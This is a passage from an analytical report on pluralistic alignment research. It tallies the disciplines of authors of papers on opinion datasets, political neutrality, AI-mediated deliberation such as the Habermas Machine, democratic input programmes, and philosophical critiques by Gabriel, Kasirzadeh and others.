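An opinion about abortion is also different from a preference about how a chatbot should discuss it. Someone who opposes abortion may want the chatbot to agree or to set out both sides. Opinion polls can't distinguish these users, so Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected new data in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through an online platform. Each person answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI system, then held conversations with some of 21 models and rated the answers. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, many on topics that participants chose because people around them disagree.

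The twelve authors come from universities, companies and non-profits, and none lists a department. Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale have Oxford Internet Institute email addresses. The institute is a social science department that also employs computer scientists, so they count as "other social science". The other ten authors' fields can't be determined from their affiliations, though most publish on language processing. One of them, He He, helped to organise the 2024 Pluralistic Alignment Workshop. The economist Maximilian Kasy advised on one experiment and is named in the acknowledgements.

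Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on whom they asked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Even the most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown beside three others.

They also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole US sample was, if anything, slightly higher than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off.

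PRISM's sample is limited too, since all the participants speak English and it still leans towards white, Western and educated people. But this team built the survey and chose its questions, so the same people supplied the data and wrote the paper.

### Political neutrality

The opinion datasets show how far a model's views lean from a population's. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model could avoid leaning at all. Their position paper appeared at ICML, and four of its twelve authors (Jillian Fisher, Liwei Jiang, Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi) had also co-written the roadmap. The same DARPA contract helped fund both papers.

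Of the twelve co-authors, one (8%) lists an affiliation in political science, Margaret Roberts of the University of California, San Diego. Two (17%) list communication, Jennifer Pan and Ruth Appel, both at Stanford. The other nine list computer science, electrical engineering or statistics. Counted by doctorate, political science has two co-authors, because Pan's doctorate is in government, Harvard's name for political science.

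Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality is impossible in principle as well as in practice. A model's moderate answers still express a position, and its silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance, over others. On this view, removing the slant that Santurkar and colleagues measured wouldn't make a model neutral.

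But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, the model can refuse, reply without answering directly, present all the reasonable views, or label its answer as biased. Of the other four, three apply to a whole system and one to the range of systems people can choose from.

Some kinds of neutrality conflict with each other. Under "uniform neutrality", a conservative and a liberal who ask the same question get the same answer, while under "reflective neutrality" each gets an answer that matches their own leanings. A developer who promises a neutral chatbot could mean either.

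The paper draws on political theory more than the roadmap does. It borrows the name "reasonable pluralism" from Rawls for the option of presenting all reasonable views, which it calls closely related to the roadmap's Overton pluralism. Their formal definitions are nearly the same (a set of reasonable answers), so Rawls adds little to the method.

Fisher and colleagues take their definition of neutrality partly from Rawls's account of what a state may do, and say in one sentence that the same abstract principles apply to private developers. A political theorist would probably want an argument here, because a state can force people to obey it and a citizen can't easily switch to another. One could reply that a few companies now supply chatbots to a very large public, but the paper doesn't make this case. It also quotes Raz in support, though the book it quotes argues against neutrality as an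 ideal for governments.

Empirical political science is more clearly useful for the paper's proposed "political nutrition label", which would report a model's leanings on several scales, such as economic ideology, social ideology and attitudes to the establishment. Political scientists developed these distinctions because a single left-right scale hides them, and without them the label would report only one score.

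The experiment tested which approximations models already used. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. These results are rough because the researchers chose the desired behaviour for each type of question themselves, and GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own. Human checks on a small sample matched its classifications 75% of the time.

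### Similar work in 2026

Several papers from 2026 continue both lines of research. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares models with the spread of Americans' poll answers on political issues, and *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) covers how favourably voters saw the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) has people rate the neutrality of AI answers, and its references include the *American Journal of Political Science*. These subjects are close to political science, but a paper's subject and references don't show who wrote it, as OpinionQA shows.

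One project that reuses a survey has ties to the institute that runs it. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a collection of prompts that Rupprecht, Fröhling and colleagues built from the German General Social Survey. Two team members, Claudia Wagner and Markus Strohmaier, have worked at GESIS, which runs the survey, although both trained in computer science. The papers of 2022 and 2025 are still the clearest examples of political scientists as co-authors.

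### Supplying data, co-writing and setting the question

| Paper | Authors | Computing | Empirical political science | Other social science | Unknown | Source of the human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | ANES and an earlier survey about partisans |
| Santurkar and colleagues | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Pew |
| Durmus and colleagues | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | Pew, World Values Survey |
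| Kirk and colleagues | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | Their own sample |
| Fisher and colleagues | 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | None |

The table uses the departments and email addresses printed on the papers. The five papers have 53 different authors, counting Esin Durmus, who worked on two, only once. Four authors (8%) are political scientists, and they appear on two of the five papers (40%). Both shares are far higher than at the 2024 workshop. No author lists a philosophy department, and Askell is the only one known to have a doctorate in philosophy.

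Political scientists helped show that a model could reproduce the answers of different groups before the roadmap made this a goal, and the computing researchers who followed cited their work. All four papers with human data also use survey research.

Control is more divided. Political scientists edit *Political Analysis*, but the other four papers appeared at computing conferences. The survey organisations also have control that a list of workshop organisers doesn't show, because they decide which questions others can reuse.

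Political scientists did less to shape the question now studied in pluralistic alignment. Argyle and colleagues wanted a tool for studying voters. Santurkar and colleagues asked whose opinions a model reflects, but described their dataset as a probe and warned developers against optimising for it indiscriminately. They noted that matching the population might not even be desirable, since some of its views are racist. Sorensen and colleagues contrast their position with this one, arguing that developers should often try to increase such measures of pluralism. So twelve authors in computing took the step from measuring a population's opinions to making them a target for AI systems. That step most needed a political argument about why a model should answer as the public does.

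## Researchers of deliberation and democratic input to AI

Deliberative democrats, a school of political theorists, hold that public decisions get their authority from discussion among equals. They therefore care more about what people think after talking a question over than about what an opinion poll records beforehand. Their best-known practical tool is the citizens' assembly, in which organisers choose a small representative group by lot, brief it and let it deliberate. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* starts from what the political scientist James Fishkin called a "trilemma": it is hard to include everyone, treat them equally and have them think carefully all at once.

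Since 2022 AI companies have borrowed deliberative methods to ask members of the public how AI systems should behave or to build systems that help people deliberate. Political theorists seem more likely to lead this part of pluralistic alignment than any other.

### DeepMind's search for agreement

Two years before the roadmap, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) objected in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* that the usual training fits a model to one prototypical user. They trained a language model to read a few people's opinions on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits, and write a statement that all of them could accept. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each of 16 drafts, and a welfare function combined these predictions into one score per draft.

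The roadmap's label "Rawlsian" comes from this paper, which cites Rawls. But Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the Rawlsian rule and ordinary averaging in either the average or the lowest rating that people gave the statements. The welfare functions still gave the system a way to choose between drafts.

All eleven authors list DeepMind as an affiliation, and Matthew Botvinick and Christopher Summerfield also list universities. Both publish in psychology and neuroscience, so this report counts them as "other social science". It counts the other nine as unknown. The team cites Fishkin on deliberation and thanks the philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom the roadmap's team also thanked later.

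### The Habermas Machine

Seven of the eleven went on to build a successor, the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes it in the journal *Science*. The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, mostly in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine drafted 16 group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and used a voting rule to choose one. It repeated this to produce several statements, which the group ranked. The participants then wrote private critiques of the winner, which the machine used to write revised statements.

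The voting rule replaced the 2022 welfare function. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* argues for voting because adding up ratings assumes that people's strength of feeling can be compared, and may reward those who exaggerate. The rule also satisfies independence of clones. David Parkes, a co-author of *Generative Social Choice*, was one of five people who joined the team for this paper.

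One experiment compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators. In each of 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others liked. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

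Groups that used the machine also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person switching to the larger side in one of every five discussions. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

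The statements still reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the participants in divided groups, on average, and Tessler and colleagues estimated that their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. However, people moved towards the majority's view more often than away from it.

Finally, the team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises such assemblies, had recruited them to match the UK population. After three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison had risen from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit had not changed.

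### What the name takes from Habermas

Tessler and colleagues named the machine after the German theorist Jürgen Habermas, who, as they put it, proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. They share his hope of agreement, but their procedure leaves out most of the process he had in mind, in which people give one another reasons, challenge them, and are moved only by the better argument. Participants do not reply to one another. Each writes privately to the machine, which looks for a statement that the group will endorse.

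Habermas also distinguished a consensus, which all sides accept for the same reasons, from a compromise, which each side can accept for its own reasons. The machine's voting rule counts only rankings, so it can't distinguish the two. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as "fair compromises".

A defender could reply that real meetings are also far from Habermas's ideal, because some people talk more than others and some say what they think the group wants to hear. Tessler and colleagues argue that writing in private avoids both problems, but they accept that their method loses non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. The machine also doesn't check facts, and the virtual assembly had no fact-finding phase or expert testimony. They recommend using the machine only within a larger deliberative process. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the *Communications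 of the ACM* blog, similarly calls for AI that enhances the "human and relational elements" of democratic participation.

Habermas's theory fails the use test because the procedure would be the same under the paper's more modest term, "caucus mediator". A caucus mediator meets each party privately before proposing a settlement. Social choice theory passes because it supplies the voting rule. Citizens' assemblies pass in part because the last experiment based its sample and format on them.

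All twelve authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Parkes also lists computer science at Harvard, Summerfield experimental psychology at Oxford, and Botvinick Yale Law School. A count by affiliation would therefore put Botvinick, a neuroscientist, under law. Doctorates are a better guide to the authors' fields. At least five of the twelve trained in psychology or neuroscience, and Georgina Evans did her doctorate in Harvard's government department. The psychologists' influence is easy to see in the experiments, which compare groups under controlled conditions and follow a preregistered plan.

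### The ten teams that OpenAI funded

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "setting up a democratic process" to decide what rules AI systems should follow (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), OpenAI staff and outside experts in democratic governance chose the winners, aiming for a range of backgrounds and approaches.

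The project list from OpenAI (2023) names 53 people. Most of their fields can be worked out from the job titles on OpenAI's page about the teams' demonstration day, *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), or, for academics who give no department, from their published work. Eighteen (34%) are in computing, at least six of them in human-computer interaction. Colin Irwin is the only political scientist, as he was at the 2024 workshop. Lisa Schirch, Jeff Hancock and Sunny Liu are in other social sciences, the last two in communication. None of the 53 has a known post in philosophy or political theory.

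The remaining 31 (58%) are "other or unknown", a more varied group here than elsewhere. It includes lawyers, start-up founders, designers, staff of the Philippine news organisation Rappler, and members of vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for consulting the public online. A count of university departments would miss most of the people who had run public consultations before.

Many of the projects depend on a practice from outside computing. One team, mostly from the University of Washington, asked experts and members of the public to judge example cases, which could then guide an AI system as precedents guide a court. Schirch and Irwin worked with Andrew Konya of the company Remesh on a way to draft policies from large online dialogues. At the demonstration day, the team estimated that it had done in two weeks what might take six months in peacekeeping. More than 72% of Democrats, of Republicans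 and of independents supported its guidelines, even on vaccine information. The *Generative Social Choice* team was also among the ten, with a method that guarantees proportional representation.

Anthropic ran a similar project, Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Seven people wrote the paper, five from Anthropic and two, Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, from the non-profit. The academic fields of all seven can't be determined from their affiliations. Esin Durmus, one of the Anthropic staff, had worked on both opinion datasets.

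### How much power the public gets

The "democracy levels" framework is meant to show when a company consults the public carefully and then ignores the answer. Its levels describe how much of a decision an organisation has handed over. Aviv Ovadya and seven others presented a first version at the 2024 Pluralistic Alignment Workshop. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) expanded it into a position paper, *Democratic AI is Possible*, which appeared at ICML in 2025. The paper's example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

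| Level | Who decides the rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone |
| L1 | The public recommends, and the company interprets the recommendations |
| L2 | The public writes the rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | The public's rules are binding if they are feasible |
| L4 | A binding process also starts automatically when a set condition is met |
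| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes |

On this scale, Collective Constitutional AI moved Anthropic from L0 towards L1. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some of the principles, and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles for a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues write that the project could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set in advance its criteria for accepting or changing the principles.

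The level alone doesn't show how democratic a process is. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, is at L4 because its rulings bind the company, but it wasn't designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative but are at L1 because they only inform the company. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to commit itself and the public's trust.

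The framework's structure comes partly from engineering, since the car industry's levels of self-driving also describe control passing from one party to another, but its content is political. Ovadya and colleagues take their definition of democracy, which requires some equality among participants at an essential stage of the decision, from an encyclopedia article by the philosophers Thomas Christiano and Sameer Bajaj. They justify democracy by drawing on Habermas, Cristina Lafont, Philip Pettit, David Estlund and Hélène Landemore, among others. Without the idea that power must pass to the people affected, the framework would have nothing to measure, so political theory passes the use test more clearly here than in the Habermas Machine.

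The first version had eight authors, including one philosopher, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (13%). Six more joined them for the second version, so philosophy's share of authors fell to 7%. Of the other thirteen authors, five list universities and publish in computing, and eight list a company, a foundation or no affiliation. As with the roadmap, some theorists appear in the acknowledgements instead, including the political theorist Danielle Allen and the philosopher Seth Lazar.

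### Counting the five groups

| Group | People | Computing | Philosophy and political theory | Empirical political science | Other social science | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Tessler and colleagues | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| OpenAI's grant teams | 53 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 31 |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
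| Ovadya and colleagues | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The 97 names belong to 84 people, and only Kasirzadeh is known to hold a post in philosophy or political theory. That is about 1%, the same as at the 2024 workshop, though two-thirds of the names here are "other or unknown" and a few of those people may have trained as philosophers. The network is also small, and its groups overlap. Five members of the OpenAI teams worked on the expanded levels paper, as did Michiel Bakker, who had worked on both DeepMind systems.

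Theorists had more influence over the grants than the author count suggests. OpenAI doesn't name its selection committee, but it thanks Landemore, Kasirzadeh and Ovadya in its 2024 report, and Landemore is listed as a speaker at the demonstration day although she was on none of the teams. They were most likely advisers. OpenAI kept control and could use or ignore the results, so the programme was at most at L1 on Ovadya's scale. To continue the work, OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers, and in the report it invites research engineers to apply.

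### What deliberative democrats wrote about AI

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, is the clearest case of a deliberative democrat who has written about AI herself. *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (Landemore, 2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund, responds to the fear that AI will concentrate power in technology companies and replace human decisions. She argues that societies can still shape AI, and that it could help democratic institutions hear from citizens. In the same year she published a book chapter on whether AI could bring deliberative democracy "to the masses".

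In these works, Landemore asks what AI can do for democracy, whereas pluralistic alignment research is mostly about how an AI system should treat people who disagree. The Habermas Machine addresses her question, and Tessler and colleagues cite her chapter along with two of her earlier works. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also cites her 2023 work. The roadmap, by contrast, cites her only for the general point that diverse ideas improve deliberation, and Ovadya and colleagues base their case for democracy on her earlier books. So alignment researchers read Landemore mainly for her theory of democracy.

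Theorists developed the ideal of public deliberation, and companies took the first practical steps toward applying it to AI, usually citing the theorists' books. Fishkin, Habermas and Landemore had worked out how a public should deliberate long before anyone applied the idea to language models. DeepMind's researchers had a working system in 2022, before Landemore's chapter and article came out, though a chapter like hers may have circulated earlier as a draft. This history fits the theorist account better than anything in the roadmap does, except that hardly any theorists were co-authors.

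Ovadya had already made the connection in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*. It describes four changes that could make democracy fit for AI: representative deliberation, the use of AI to assist it, organisations that run such processes as a service, and democratic control of online platforms. He presents these as a way to make transnational decisions, including decisions about AI alignment. The journal's profile *Aviv Ovadya* lists research centres and foundations but no department, so his field counts as unknown, and the essay does not add to the theorists' share even though it appeared in a political journal.

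The political scientists Farrell and Han (2025) have since criticized this literature in *AI and Democratic Publics*. They cite Ovadya's 2023 work as part of a growing body of research on whether AI can improve the institutions that aggregate people's opinions. They object that this research relies on strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works, which influence which questions researchers ask. The Habermas Machine is open to the same objection, since it is built on the assumption that a group's main difficulty is finding words its members can all endorse.

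## Papers by philosophers and political theorists

Deliberative democrats influenced the companies' public consultations mainly through their books and advice. A few philosophers have also written about how AI should treat people with different values, one of them four years before the roadmap.

### Gabriel's question

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked how people who disagree about values should decide which principles to build into AI, and who has the right to make that decision. He released a first version in January 2020, and *Minds and Machines*, a journal on philosophy and AI, published it that October. The article's keywords include "political theory".

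Iason Gabriel has a doctorate in political philosophy from Oxford, according to his profile on the website of MINT Lab, Lazar's research group. He also taught political theory at Oxford, according to Baird (2026), in *There's this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?*. His article lists only DeepMind as his affiliation, so this report classifies his field as unknown by affiliation and as political theory by doctorate.

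Gabriel first considers whether an AI system should follow people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if they were well informed, or their interests, and he finds a problem with each. For example, preferences can be malicious, and people who have never had much may have learned to want little. He concludes that AI should follow moral principles, which leaves the question of whose principles it should follow.

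Gabriel takes his answer from Rawls, who observed that reasonable people hold different beliefs about what is good. Even someone who discovered the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone by evidence and argument. Building the theory into a powerful AI system would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel thinks theorists should instead look for principles that people with different beliefs can all accept as fair. He writes that the problem is in this sense "political not metaphysical", echoing the title of an article by Rawls.

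Gabriel outlines three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people endorse for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred and others because rights promote welfare, so AI that respected human rights would not force either group to adopt the other's beliefs. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things and give little guidance on what AI should try to achieve. The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and might want it to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. The third is to combine people's views through voting and public discussion, which can show that people have actually endorsed a principle.

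On the priority test, this article is the strongest evidence for the theorist account. Gabriel twice describes his proposals as approaches to "pluralistic value alignment", which is almost the later field's name. He was also in early contact with technical researchers, and he thanks Michiel Bakker and Martin Chadwick, who two years later co-wrote the paper on DeepMind's first system for finding agreement. But he was not the first to apply voting theory to alignment, and he cites Baum and Prasad, who wrote about it in 2017 and 2018.

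Gabriel and the roadmap also mean different things by pluralism. Gabriel wants one set of principles that everyone can accept, whereas the roadmap proposes a model whose answers reflect people's different views. In the invented city arguing about car-free streets, the roadmap's three targets describe what a chatbot could tell the residents. Gabriel would ask which of those targets the residents could accept as a fair rule for a chatbot they all share, a question the roadmap doesn't try to settle.

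### Raters who disagree

Computer scientists had their own reason to care about disagreement, because much of language processing depends on labels that annotators give to texts. Developers usually keep the majority's label for each text and discard the rest. In 2015, five years before Gabriel's article, the computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that disagreement between annotators carries information and is not simply error.

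Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a way to choose whose labels count. One of their examples is detecting toxic comments online, where on average more than a third of annotators disagree with a "toxic" label. They report that, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a standard classifier scores 0.95 against the majority's labels but only 0.73 once the other annotators' labels are included.

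Gordon and colleagues built a system that learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The user specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system then repeatedly draws annotators who match, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the raters in a large existing dataset, and they changed 14% of the verdicts.

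Six of the seven authors list Stanford, and Kayur Patel lists Apple. None gives a department, but three have computer science email addresses and two others publish in human-computer interaction, so five count as computing researchers. Jeffrey Hancock is in communication, and Patel's field can't be determined from the Apple affiliation.

Gordon and colleagues borrowed from political thought. They draw on the criticism that unexamined majority rule in government tends to exclude minorities, and mention safeguards such as a second legislative chamber. The comparison with a jury is looser, because the simulated jurors never talk to one another, and "weighted panel" would describe the software equally well. But there would be little reason to let anyone choose who sits on the panel without the aim of protecting minorities. The idea of limiting majority rule therefore narrowly passes the use test,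 although none of the researchers is a political theorist.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which Gordon also co-wrote, takes more of its method from this paper than from Gabriel. Its first sentence cites Gabriel, beside two papers by AI researchers, for the statement that alignment aims to make a system work with human intentions and values. Gabriel wrote about the general question earlier, but the roadmap's jury benchmark comes from research on raters and doesn't depend on his argument.

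### Kasirzadeh's critique and Lazar's keynote

Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher, reviewed papers on pluralistic alignment in an October talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, and concluded that many were "not at all rooted in any theoretical understanding of value pluralism".

Her main complaint is that developers make many choices without defending them. Some of these choices are about content, such as what to count as a value, which people to ask, how to measure their answers and how to combine them. Others are about authority, that is, what makes the choices about content legitimate. Suppose a company asks 1,000 Americans to compare pairs of chatbot answers, averages the results and sells the chatbot worldwide. Its choices of sample, pairs and averaging are about content. Whether it was entitled to make them for users in Kenya is a question of authority.

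*Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, a NeurIPS abstract with the same title as her talk, sorts such choices into criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. Even three options under each of these five headings would give 3⁵ = 243 ways to build a "pluralistic" system, so testing one of them gives little evidence about the rest. The abstract calls recent pluralistic efforts "theoretically fragile and democratically suspect".

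In her workshop paper, Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial variety hides a monistic approach. A chatbot that offers three tones of voice but always gives the same advice would be an example. She also argues that there is no single correct way to implement value pluralism, since insisting on one would contradict pluralism. She proposes "value cards" to record the choices a developer has made.

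Her criticism is too strong for some papers, such as *Value Kaleidoscope* by Sorensen and colleagues, whose dataset depends on value pluralism. But it fits much of the work on opinion surveys and raters, which concerns people who disagree. Two people who think only happiness matters can still disagree about car-free streets, and one person can be torn between honesty and kindness. A developer can therefore match a population's spread of opinion without taking a position on value pluralism.

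Kasirzadeh also refers developers to fields outside philosophy. She says that psychologists, economists and anthropologists have studied value pluralism well, and she suggests psychological theories such as Shalom Schwartz's account of basic human values. She mentions theories of democracy but does not name political theorists among the experts.

Lazar gave a keynote on the field's philosophical foundations at the NeurIPS workshop, two months after Stone's talk. Neither talk's listing has an abstract, and talks are harder than papers to cite and build on. Lazar had been in touch with this debate since at least 2020, when Gabriel thanked him. But he spoke about foundations ten months after the roadmap's definitions appeared, when papers at the same workshop already used them.

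### From preferences to social roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the longest philosophical argument against preference-based alignment, was written mostly by computer scientists. The paper lists its four authors under MIT, Berkeley, University College London and Cambridge, without departments, so all four count as unknown by affiliation. Their training and publications put Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and Hal Ashton in computing and Matija Franklin in psychology. The article appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading philosophy journal, so it would count as philosophy by venue but not by author.

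Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach. It assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences, that numbers called utilities can represent those preferences, and that AI should maximise the total. The usual technical argument for maximising a total relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of everyone's:

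U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, Uᵢ(x) is its utility for person i, and wᵢ is the weight that person receives.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute the assumptions. They argue that people can't always rank two options, and that comparing one person's utility with another's needs a moral justification that the theory doesn't provide. In their example, users would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. If 90 users each gained 1 point and ten writers each lost 5, weighting everyone equally would give a total of 90 − 50 = 40, which favors allowing the chatbot. They suggest that the writers might have a veto instead, and justify it by the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that principles must be ones nobody could reasonably reject.

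"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A good assistant would help someone with a hard choice without pretending to know which option was better. The paper argues that RLHF already works partly this way, because raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

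Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the clearest case of technical researchers taking up a philosopher's argument. They cite a 2023 paper by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for the idea of standards that suit a role. They also quote Gabriel's view that an AI system should do what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society", but object that it is far from clear how to put this into practice. So they narrow it to what a system ought to do in a particular role.

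### A philosopher's case for governance

LaCroix (2026) presented *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* to a computing audience at a conference on fairness and accountability in Montreal. He lists only Durham University as his affiliation, but he works in its philosophy department and has a doctorate in logic and the philosophy of science.

LaCroix borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, where one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent. He treats the AI system as the agent, and misalignment can arise from its objectives, from limits on what people can find out about it, and from conflicts between the people it is meant to serve. A system with the right objective can therefore still cause problems if nobody can check its work.

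LaCroix uses predictive policing as an example of these causes reinforcing one another. Biased arrest records distort the system's objective and hide the distortion from the people who use the system. The residents it affects most are the least able to correct it, so in practice their interests count for less. LaCroix concludes that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. He thinks institutions have to keep answering it, because no technical design can settle it.

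LaCroix cites Gabriel for the distinction between the technical and normative parts of alignment, and objects that recognising a normative part doesn't help anyone choose the values. The objection is fair to the distinction but not to the rest of Gabriel's article, which proposes three ways to choose principles. LaCroix's framework can show whose interests a system neglects, but it has no rule for settling conflicts between those interests. It passes the use test for economics, since its three sources of misalignment come from adapting the principal-agent model. LaCroix also cites social choice and deliberative democracy as ways to reconcile people's values, but the framework doesn't depend on either.

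| Work | Where it appeared | Authors | Philosophy by affiliation | Philosophy by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel | *Minds and Machines* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kasirzadeh | Workshop at NeurIPS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | *Philosophical Studies* | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LaCroix | Conference on fairness and accountability | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of these seven authors, one (14%) has a printed affiliation in philosophy or political theory, and three (43%) trained in those fields. Counting by affiliation leaves out Gabriel, the most important author for the theorist account.

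### What later papers cite the philosophers for

Four later papers give some idea of how other researchers use the work of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. Two are the roadmap and the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The others are *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), on what AI agents need before anyone can align them, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), in which Smart, Ahmed and colleagues review alignment research.

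| Paper | Whom it cites | Where | What the citation supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* | Gabriel | First sentence | A general definition of alignment |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Gabriel, Kasirzadeh | Main argument | The proposal to align AI with social roles |
| *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* | Kasirzadeh | Background | The point that someone must have authority to choose values |
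| Smart and colleagues | Gabriel, Kasirzadeh | Introduction, related work and method | Criticism of earlier research, and evidence of a turn to pluralism |

One of the four papers uses the philosophers for a design proposal, one for a definition, and two for background. Two of the papers cite Gabriel in the opening paragraph. Smart and colleagues cite him there for the belief that aligning AI with human values could avert catastrophes, which his article does not argue. They later cite him accurately on researchers' failure to say what moral values are. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* reports Kasirzadeh's point correctly.

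The sample is small and probably leans toward philosophy, so fewer than a quarter of technical papers are likely to use the argument. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which presents a technical method, may be more typical. Its account of the field covers the roadmap, then datasets, benchmarks and training methods. Of the works in that account, I would count only *Value Kaleidoscope*, which Tasioulas co-wrote, as having a philosopher among its authors.

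Some papers draw more on Isaiah Berlin than on either living philosopher. Berlin held that people's values conflict, and *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues on that basis that developers should keep measures of fairness that conflict too. Suppose a university has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in one group and 20 in the other. If it admits the 70 qualified applicants, it satisfies equal opportunity, which requires qualified applicants to have the same chance in both groups. But it fails demographic parity, which requires equal admission rates, because the rates are 50% and 20%.

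*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from Berlin, that keeping several scores only postpones the conflict. The roadmap's multi-objective benchmark, for instance, ranks neither the bold nor the cautious style above the other, but a chatbot has to answer in one of them. It must weight the scores, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, and weighting assumes the common unit that Berlin denied. This objection is strong against a fixed weighted sum but weaker against Gabriel's approach, because the people affected could vote on which style to use for a type of question without agreeing that helpfulness and harmlessness share a unit. *The Specification Trap* would probably reply that someone still has to apply the voters' rule to each case, which means comparing the values again.

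### Simplification as the price of measurement

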